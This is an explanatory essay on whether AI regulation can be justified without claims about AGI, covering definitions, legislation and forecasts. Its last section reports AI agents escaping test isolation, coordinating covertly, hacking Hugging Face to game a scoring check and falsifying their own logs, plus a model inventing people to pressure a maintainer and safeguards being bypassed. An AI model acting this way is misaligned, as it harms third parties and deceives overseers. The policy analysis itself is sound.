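# Whether AI policy should be justified independently of claims about artificial general intelligence

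## What it means to justify AI policy without AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. Many people who want governments to regulate the most capable AI systems cite the approach of AGI as their reason. Others think that what existing systems can do, and the harm they have already caused, is reason enough. Both camps may support the same bill, but their different reasons matter when deciding how far it should go, how soon it must take effect, and whether it would still be worth having if AGI never came.

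### The terms

According to *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of the word on jasmi.news, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg brought the term AGI into use in 2002, partly to distinguish their subject from "narrow" AI that can do only one task. There is still no agreed test for AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of scientists, requires human performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57% by that measure.

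Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the word roughly this way, as does the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 call for a ban on developing it. The word has since gained two other meanings in American politics. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a proposal announced by members of Congress Sanders and Casar in September 2026, covers systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which is closer to what most people call AGI. The same month, President Trump directed his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*), so the phrase may mean any AI in a recent federal document.

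Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the few developers that build them. Because this boundary moves as models improve, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for computing power. California's Senate Bill 53 does set one, counting a model as frontier if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

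Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during its training. Users can then run and alter the model without restriction (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026). The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so any rule that relies on the developer to switch a model off will not work for those copies.

### Forecasts, justifications and motives

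People often confuse forecasts, justifications and motives when they argue about AI policy. A forecast is a claim about what will happen and when, such as "AGI will arrive by 2030". A justification is the reason the state may impose a particular rule, even on people who object to it. A motive is what makes an advocate care enough to work on the subject.

A forecast about AI can be part of the case for a policy without being the whole case. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode from December 2026, Wiblin cites evidence that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do essentially all the work of developing their successors, might become possible as soon as summer 2027. On that forecast, any brake on the process has to be in place within nine months. The plan Wiblin defends would let California cap the computing power a company gives to AI-run AI research,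 order emergency shutdowns and place companies under continuing independent evaluation. If the forecast is wrong, the deadline no longer applies and the cap loses much of its purpose, but shutdown powers and outside evaluators might still be worth having for unrelated reasons.

The confusion also helps opponents of regulation. When the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump replied that talk of AI destroying the world was a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Even if he is right, the question remains of what to do about AI agents like those from OpenAI that had hacked another tech company, Hugging Face, that summer. Two House members cited that incident, rather than any prediction about AGI, when they announced a bill on the oversight of agents.

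What motivates an AI policy can also differ from what justifies it or triggers its requirements. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, observe that fear of catastrophe can bring attention, money and political momentum to rules that also deal with discrimination and privacy. A legislator can vote for such a rule without sharing the fear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all aim to build something like AGI, but their internal safety frameworks, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes, call for stronger precautions when a model shows a specific dangerous capability, whether or not it has been found to be generally intelligent.

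### The weak claim and the strong claim

"AI policy should not depend on AGI" can mean two things. The weak independence claim is that regulation of frontier AI can be justified without assuming that AGI is near or coming. The strong independence claim is that claims about AGI should carry no weight in deciding AI policy.

Neither the weak claim nor the strong one implies the other. Someone can accept the weak claim without the strong one, just as a town may have good reason to build a flood wall because of last year's flood alone and still want to know whether the sea is rising, since the answer affects how high to build. Conversely, someone who rejects every argument from AGI may decide that the remaining arguments do not justify new regulation either.

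Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* accepts the weak claim and rejects the strong one, arguing that the case for acting is sufficient without AGI but stronger with it. According to the article, someone with expertise and bad intentions needs only a model with powerful biological capabilities to develop a new bioweapon, and large-scale cyberattacks do not require general intelligence either. Less obviously dangerous abilities can also cause harm. The extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, may have played a part in several suicides. People who think AGI is a fantasy therefore still have reason to worry about AI. But the article also says that nobody should stop worrying about AGI, which "poses unique and terrifying risks of its own".

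The article may concede too much when it lists loss of control among the risks that "do rely on the existence of AGI". That is plausible for loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, where systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In a looser sense, loss of control covers any AI system acting outside its developer's or user's authority in ways they cannot readily stop. The Hugging Face attack comes much closer to this looser sense, and people could be alarmed by OpenAI's agents without considering them AGI.

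### The argument, premise by premise

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has given a compact version of the argument from AGI. We are racing, writes Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, towards a world with entities that are smarter than humans and pursue their own goals, and we have no reliable method for keeping those goals compatible with ours. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) supplies a further step, that seizing control is often the best strategy for an agent whatever its goal happens to be. Written out in full, with the steps that advocates usually leave unsaid, the argument runs roughly like this:

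1. Developers will build AGI, probably soon. *(The independence claim removes this premise.)*
2. Such systems could pursue goals of their own and take control away from people.
3. Nobody has a reliable way to prevent that.
4. Companies and countries in a race will not wait until somebody finds one.
5. The damage could be irreversible, so a legislature that waits for proof may get no chance to act on it.
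6. The state may restrict private activity to prevent damage on that scale.
7. Therefore the state should regulate frontier developers now.

An argument for AI policy can assume that AGI is near, that it will come eventually, or only that it is possible. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, needs only the last assumption. It defines "transformative AI" as AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and argues that anyone who thinks such AI is possible should want governments to go to great lengths to keep their options open. This argument would hold even if AGI were fifty years away, but it is not fully independent of claims about AGI, because someone who thinks the idea is incoherent has no reason to accept it.

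Deleting the premise outright leaves a hole, because the second and third premises are about a kind of system that the argument no longer assumes. What has to go in its place is a claim about particular abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* supplies the general form: dangerous capabilities may precede AGI "under any definition", in fields such as cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion. The rest of the argument then needs rebuilding:

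1. Systems that exist now, or the next generation of them, can do specific things that cause serious harm.
2. Some people will misuse those abilities, or some AI agents will exceed their instructions, often enough to matter.
3. The safeguards that developers use do not reliably prevent this.
4. Existing law does not give developers enough reason to fix it.
5. A particular rule would reduce the harm by more than the rule costs.
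6. Therefore the state should impose that rule.

This version still relies on prediction. A Lawfare article written after the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 argued for targeted regulation because the next generation of models *may* have dangerous capabilities, with a likelihood high enough to justify acting. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) records that advocates of frontier rules, including some in industry, still admitted in early 2025 that the harms they had in mind had not occurred. These were forecasts about testable abilities, over a shorter period than forecasts of AGI. The evidence has grown since. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could cite several developers that had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Failing to rule out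 a risk is weaker evidence than demonstrating it, and much of the dispute over evidence concerns this difference.

The premise about existing law is new, and it is probably the hardest one to defend. Someone worried about fraud, hacking or a badly designed chatbot has to ask whether existing law is adequate, because it already prohibits much of this. The question hardly arises for someone who expects machines to take control from humanity. The conclusion is also narrower. The argument from AGI, if it succeeds, supports sweeping action, while the argument without it supports only individual rules, each of which needs its own justification.

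Advocates who justify a policy without appealing to AGI gain a more stable case for it, because policies that rest on beliefs about AGI tend to change when those beliefs do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

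### How the question arose

Two public statements in 2023 tied AI policy to the prospect of machines that outdo people. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, a group of AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October, *Policy need not wait for consensus on AGI*, an article in the Indian business newspaper Mint, argued against waiting for AGI to make policy, pointing to bias, plagiarism, job losses and risks to security and privacy.

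In 2024 the debate turned to California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have placed safety duties on large developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly out of concern for innovation, according to Kiowa County Press. Later state bills dropped some of its most disputed provisions, such as liability for developers, and focused on transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Early in 2025 the idea that AGI was imminent became respectable among officials. Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's special adviser on AI, discussed the approach of AGI at length with the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, published that March, Salvaggio (2025) criticises that conversation, among other things, and warns policymakers not to invest in the promise of AGI as the industry had. The article draws on *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal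 of AI research* (2025), which Salvaggio co-wrote. Much of its criticism concerns AGI as a goal for governments to pursue, and only indirectly AGI as a danger to regulate. For instance, Salvaggio objects to people who accept rising energy use now in the hope that AGI will later explain how to fix the climate. Salvaggio advises officials to distrust industry proposals that put AGI at the centre and to demand specific claims about what a system can do. This leans towards the strong independence claim, though Salvaggio does not put it in those terms.

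The article's main evidence does not quite fit its headline. In a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The question was about method, so a researcher who expected AGI within five years through some new technique could have answered with the majority. The answers are also old by the standards of the field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI first reached the gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems only after January 2025. The researchers may still be right about scaling, but by late 2026 the 76% figure reflects opinions about much weaker systems. Salvaggio's advice to demand specifics does not depend on the survey and holds up better.

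Political interest in AI risk was low for a while after that. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, blames sensational voices of 2023 and 2024 for a backlash that left "AI opportunity, not AI risk" driving many decisions. Interest rose again during 2026. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill with binding duties for large frontier developers (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills before Congress by early December. Both recorded harms and predictions of catastrophe contributed to this interest. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* credits recorded attacks, while WLRN also mentions a researcher who resigned from Anthropic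 with the warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade".

Three groups of critics reject the case for regulating without AGI, or doubt that it is enough. Some AGI skeptics, such as Salvaggio in Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, see the machines as fragile and suspect that "unmoored claims" about them distort policy even where nobody uses the word AGI. A second group doubts that new regulation is needed. Dean Ball holds in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that existing law, suitably adapted, can handle today's models. The investor Martin Casado, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), wants no new rules until someone understands what risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. The third group expects superintelligence and thinks that rules built around present capabilities will be far too weak, so two researchers in Common Dreams'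 *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* warn that approving models one at a time would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

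## Why AGI is hard to use as a basis for law

A legislator who is convinced that AGI is coming still has to decide what fact will trigger a new rule. People have to be able to tell what the trigger means, someone has to be able to observe it when it happens, and it has to track the harm that the law aims to prevent. A speed limit meets all three tests because it is easy to state, a police officer can measure a car's speed on the spot, and faster cars kill more people. Every definition of AGI fails at least one of these tests, though which one varies.

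Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, draws six requirements for legal definitions from European and American law. A definition should be precise and understandable. This is partly a constitutional matter in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". Officials should be able to apply the definition easily, using information they usually have. It should cover neither too much nor too little, and it should remain usable as technology advances.

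Schuett first applies these requirements to the term "artificial intelligence" and finds that existing definitions fall short. Most of them cover game-playing programs that need no regulation. Some also exclude dangerous systems. For example, defining AI as a machine that achieves its goals would exclude a self-driving car that cannot recognise pedestrians.

### Three kinds of definition

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan sort the many definitions of AGI into three kinds in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. OpenAI had just released its o3 model, which some commentators called AGI and others considered a marginal improvement.

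Some definitions of AGI are based on its effects on the world. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kapoor and Narayanan agree that such systems would matter enormously. But whether a system met this definition would be a fact about the economy, which no laboratory test of a model could establish. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people, which they think it should not. If a law took effect only when AI met this definition, legislators could delay it by closing more jobs to AI. The law would also take effect late, because much of the disruption would be over by the time statisticians could show that machines outperformed people at most paid work.

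Other definitions depend on what happens inside the system, such as whether it understands cause and effect or learns new skills as people do. This is hard to observe, so researchers have tested behaviour instead, most famously with the Turing test, and have then built systems that pass without the humanlike internals they hoped for. Kapoor and Narayanan add that AI is superhuman in some ways and worse than a toddler in others, so it will probably have large effects well before it is humanlike in every way. That is the more serious problem for a regulator, because a model that helps someone make a virus is dangerous whether or not it understands biology as a biologist does.

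The most common definitions of AGI use performance on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. For example, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines parity between humans and machines by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A regulator could check exam results, but developers can train a system for the exams without making it much more useful elsewhere. If a law imposed new duties at a certain score, companies would instead have a reason to keep their systems just below it. Performance on a physics exam is also only loosely connected to any particular harm.

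In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to avoid setting a single threshold for AGI by grading systems on a scale from "emerging" to "superhuman" AGI. According to a 2024 Scientific American article, *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, ChatGPT at the time already counted as "emerging AGI", but the researchers did not settle which tasks to test or how many of them make a system general. The scale on which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 57% raises a similar problem, because a legislator would have to pick a cutoff, and there is no reason to think that a system at 80% differs in any important way from one at 79%.

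The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that it is "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI. He is right, but a statute needs only one definition, and legislators are free to choose it. They would struggle to find a workable one, because an economic definition would apply too late, a definition based on internal workings cannot be checked, and a benchmark has little to do with the harm the law is meant to prevent.

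The vagueness may also do harm before anyone drafts a law. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes six ways that talk of AGI distorts researchers' goals. The shared word makes people think they agree on a goal when they do not. Vague goals lead to badly designed experiments and claims that nobody could refute. Choices about whose interests a system should serve get presented as technical ones. Money or prestige can settle a research agenda that nobody has justified on its merits. The appeal of a "general" tool lets researchers put off asking what it is for, and "general" has at least eight meanings in the field, from handling a variety of tasks to performing in ways that surprise people. Finally, the AGI framing excludes other disciplines and communities from setting goals.

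If this is right, it matters to regulators, who depend on researchers for their tests. Researchers who measure progress towards AGI may produce many scores for mathematics but relatively few for the harms a statute would address. It is harder to say how much the idea of AGI is to blame, because chasing benchmark scores also brings reputation and funding, as the paper points out, and would presumably continue if everyone stopped using the term.

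### The atomic bomb, and capability versus power

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AGI would differ from the atomic bomb, although people often compare the pursuit of AGI to the Manhattan Project. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had worked, and its use soon helped to end a war and changed the balance of power between states. They argue that no particular level of capability would show that AGI had been achieved. They expect its economic effects to arrive slowly, as businesses retrained staff and reorganised their work, a process that took decades with electricity. They conclude that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give policymakers no reason to do anything in particular.

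OpenAI came close to announcing AGI on 3 September 2026, when it released a model called Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). Outsiders had no agreed test for checking his remark, as the essay would lead one to expect. It is less clear that AI's effects will always be slow. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, and they want early warning systems for it. But they point out that AGI is a poor signal of recursive self-improvement, since either could arrive without the other.

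Their essay also separates capability from power. Capability is a property of the system, how well it solves the tasks it is given, while power is the ability to change the world and depends on what people let the system do. The description of "powerful AI" by Anthropic's Dario Amodei starts with capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and moves on to powers, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. On this view, AGI is the wrong legal trigger even for someone who fears catastrophe, because AGI is a measure of capability and the danger comes from power. People can decline to let AI act without oversight however capable it becomes, and regulation can reinforce the commercial reasons to decline.

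Events in the summer of 2026 made this distinction somewhat harder to maintain. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the OpenAI models that escaped their test environments in the Hugging Face attack also used publicly exposed credentials on other services. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had got into the infrastructure of three organisations. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left those models with internet access.

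Anthropic's incidents fit the distinction well, since people had set up the environment badly. OpenAI's fit less well, because the models used their hacking skill to get access that people had meant to deny them. Exposed credentials could also count as a flaw in the environment, but only if the environment includes the whole internet, which no developer designs. Past a certain level of skill, a model can use its capabilities to gain power, so a regulator cannot look only at the permissions a developer has granted. This still does not make AGI the right trigger for regulation, because the skill that mattered was hacking, and a model can be very good at hacking without matching people at most other things.

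### How far the forecasts disagree

Even if AGI cannot mark when a rule applies, legislators might still use AGI forecasts to judge how soon they need the rule. At the end of 2026, forecasts ran from "possibly already" to about 2040. Brockman was at the early end. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in November that "Minimal AGI", Legg's term, had a better than even chance of arriving before 2028, and provisionally put the chance at 65%. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expected AGI within two to three years, *The Free Press Journal* reported in October. In a November debate published by Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

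Part of this spread comes from different definitions of AGI. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. Legg's "Minimal AGI" is, judging by the name, a lower bar, and Erdil's median is for the automation of work. Two people could therefore agree about what every model released in the next ten years will be able to do and still give dates for AGI a decade apart.

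Forecasts about particular abilities are easier to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they were 20 percentage points too low. Hacking also produced the best-known incidents of the following summer.

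The forecasting record then got worse. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would reach 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

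The survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents expressed doubt, dates from March 2025, about the start of the period Todd scored, so it is now an outdated guide to timing. Todd's results do not prove the shortest timelines right either, since people can underestimate benchmark scores and revenue without being wrong about AGI. Legislators therefore face forecasts that span well over a decade, for an event that forecasters define differently.

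### What happens when bills use the words

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, matches or exceeds people across most domains or tasks, and can "potentially" alter itself in ways that "could plausibly" get round human control. A system also counts if someone could easily modify it to have all these traits. Because a system only has to match people, the bar is roughly where most people put AGI. The words "potentially" and "could plausibly" leave the condition about self-alteration open to very broad interpretation.

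The vagueness of "superintelligence" would cause little trouble in practice, because the drafters did not make developers' obligations depend on it. A developer would have to take part in a federal testing programme if training its system used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day for refusing. Officials would report to Congress on whether the tested systems might reach superintelligence, and draw up options, including nationalisation, in case it seemed likely to arise. This is a sensible way to use a vague word, because it only guides what officials study, while a countable quantity determines which developers have obligations.

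Much more depends on the definition of the term in the bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar put forward a year later. The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The definition changed within three weeks. The summary that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September covered AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Their press release at the bill's introduction, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead described an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both versions also cover an AI capable of disempowering humanity.

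Under the earlier wording, prosecutors could have argued that Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the summary, was already illegal. The later wording makes that harder, but someone would still have to decide which domains count and whether the system has to beat an average adult or the best specialist. A defendant facing prison would certainly raise the Supreme Court's rule about statutes whose meaning people have to guess. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written detailed rules. The department might fill some of these gaps, but the ban itself would depend on Congress's wording. Raus, a commentator who opposes a ban, complains that superintelligence has no technical, scientific or legal definition, and the many legal definitions proposed by late 2026 hardly answer that complaint.

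The British bill instead leaves intelligence out of its definition of superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September 2026, and the campaign group ControlAI drafted it. The text, as quoted by Mondaq, defines a superintelligence as an AI that can seriously damage national security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". More than 70 members of the two Houses asked the prime minister to support the bill, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Private members' bills rarely become law, and this one was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

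Of the three definitions, Sobel's is the most closely tied to the harm, but it is harder to observe whether a system meets it. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, an essay by a lawyer who favours a ban, objects that a law defining the forbidden thing by the disaster it causes can't be enforced until the disaster has happened. This objection doesn't quite fit the British wording, which covers what a system *can* do, and the law already bans many things, such as home-made explosives, for what they can do. But while a chemist can test an explosive safely, nobody can run a trial to see whether an AI is able to render the police ineffective, so the evidence would have to be indirect. The lawyer recommends precise thresholds on precursors, as in nuclear treaties. Sobel's bill would also let the government monitor and restrict precursors, and most of the regulation would probably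 happen through those powers in practice.

President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 renamed AI "Super Intelligence", which makes the term nearly meaningless. The order gave it the same scope as the existing statutory definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so "Super Intelligence" now includes email spam filters. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact.

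Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy used both "artificial intelligence" and "Super Intelligence". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu promised that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier models at or near real superintelligence. For now the confusion is mostly a nuisance, since the administration's order changes no statute. But if Congress enacted the administration's sense of the word, federal law would use "Super Intelligence" for a technology the government promotes, while a bill like Sanders's would use almost the same word in defining a crime.

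### Vague words can name real dangers

There may still be something to fear. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, uses "superintelligence" to mean swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that nobody could control, which is very different from AI in general. A reader can understand that well enough to be alarmed without knowing which model would qualify first. Poverty is real but has no sharp boundary either, and governments act on it by choosing an income figure that everyone knows is somewhat arbitrary.

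Defenders of vague terms can also point out that courts deal with them routinely. Schuett replies that some terms are vaguer than others, and that leaving the definition to judges only passes the problem to them. Schuett grants that lawyers in common-law countries, such as Britain and the United States, are more comfortable with leaving it to judges than lawyers in continental Europe. But judges refine a vague term case by case, usually after something has gone wrong, which works tolerably well for negligence but would work badly for a disaster that could happen only once.

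Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, has suggested that people ask when things will "get crazy" instead of when AGI will arrive. This is probably the better question for planning, because it focuses on consequences and avoids arguments about definitions. But like OpenAI's economic definition, it would not work in a statute, because nobody could apply it until the consequences had already occurred.

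Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a contested concept can be useful. They give privacy and fairness as examples, and cite the view that arguing over what privacy means helps the idea adapt to new technology. Privacy law also suggests how legislators can work with such a concept. Europe's data protection regulation restricts automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and European regulators have described automated decision-making as making decisions by technological means without human involvement. A company can check whether it makes such decisions without a theory of privacy.

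Schuett doubts that anyone could define general intelligence precisely enough for law, and similarly proposes that legislators define particular capabilities that might lead to AGI. One example is recursive self-improvement, defined as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". This would cover a chess program that gets better by playing against itself. A usable definition would have to specify what is being improved and how much of the work people still do, which is difficult when AI already does a good deal of AI research. Still, Schuett, who takes the risk of AGI seriously, and Kapoor and Narayanan, who think AGI marks no turning point, all consider this capability important.

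Schuett acknowledges that definitions based on capabilities have limits. Most capabilities are easy enough to describe and check, but a single capability covers both too much and too little. For example, industrial robots and vending machines can both move physical objects, but only the robots pose much danger. Schuett therefore recommends combining elements, such as what a system can do, what people use it for and how its developers built it. A rule about hacking might apply only to models that can break into well-defended networks and that a developer offers to the public. This would exclude many harmless systems, but it would also have missed the models that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

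## The case from dangerous capabilities and recorded harms

A law that regulates particular abilities instead of AGI needs evidence that those abilities are dangerous. The argument for such a law has five steps:

1. An AI system can be superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre at everything else.
2. Access to that system, or to others like it, spreads.
3. A single misuse or accident can then hurt many people who never agreed to the risk.
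4. The developer does not pay the full cost of that harm, and so does too little to prevent it.
5. The state therefore has a reason to act now.

Transformer's essay on narrow dangers is the clearest statement of the first step. So far, AI models have become far better than people at some tasks while remaining far worse at others. If that continues, the essay argues, the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else", which it compares to a toddler with a gun. The models behind the incidents of 2026 do not quite fit this description, because they were general-purpose models with a wide range of skills. But the argument holds as long as the danger comes from one ability, whatever else the system can do.

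There is good evidence that access to dangerous capabilities spreads, at least for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards slow the spread but don't stop it. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, although finding a method that worked on nearly any request now took several hours instead of minutes. Developers of open-weight models can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI found in October 2026 that this works for protein models, but that further training by a user might undo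 it.

The fourth step, which Transformer does not discuss, concerns who pays for the harm. It comes from economics, where the usual example is a factory that pollutes a river. The owner keeps the profit while people downstream get the dirty water, so the factory pollutes more than it would if the owner had to pay for the damage. An AI developer is in a similar position when it tests or releases a model that could break into other people's computers. The comparison is imperfect because developers do lose something through bad publicity and lawsuits. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. But a court can only make a company pay for harm that someone traces to it, and only up to what the company is worth.

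This argument gives legislators a reason to act now, but other considerations can outweigh that reason, and it does not determine which rule they should write. The case for acting now rather than later depends mostly on how quickly access spreads. If anyone can download a model with a dangerous capability about half a year after that capability first appears in a closed model, a legislature that starts work when it first appears will probably finish too late.

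Advocates often fail to distinguish past harms, abilities researchers have measured in tests, and predictions about what those abilities will lead to. The proportions of the three differ greatly between hacking, biology, persuasion and harm to users.

### Hacking

Models' hacking skills have improved quickly in tests. In the December 2025 report that Computer Weekly describes, AISI found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from under 10% two years earlier. The length of the tasks they could finish without human help was doubling every eight months. By 2026, AISI measured that length doubling every few months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. Simulated networks may be easier to attack than real ones, so these results alone would be weak evidence about real-world damage.

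The same report stated that none of the models AISI had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. About a month later, in January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems, although Anthropic did not discover this until August.

The best-known incident is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. In early July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a hacking test. Some of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the test. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate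 and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scoring program to check the records of their work and disqualify them for getting the answers improperly. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could get around this check, which OpenAI had never switched on.

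METR found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack took off, over 90% joined quickly. Many also wanted to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained small falsifications.

The investigation had limits. The roughly 1,300 records were extremely long, so the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates for the inquiry, agreed its seven questions with METR, and could remove confidential material. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions beyond what METR discloses. METR did not assess how much the attack damaged anyone's security. The exact counts may be somewhat wrong, but OpenAI does not dispute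 the main point. In its own account, OpenAI wrote that its models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and that the models accessed other organisations' systems.

AISI had a similar problem later the same month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to approve it.

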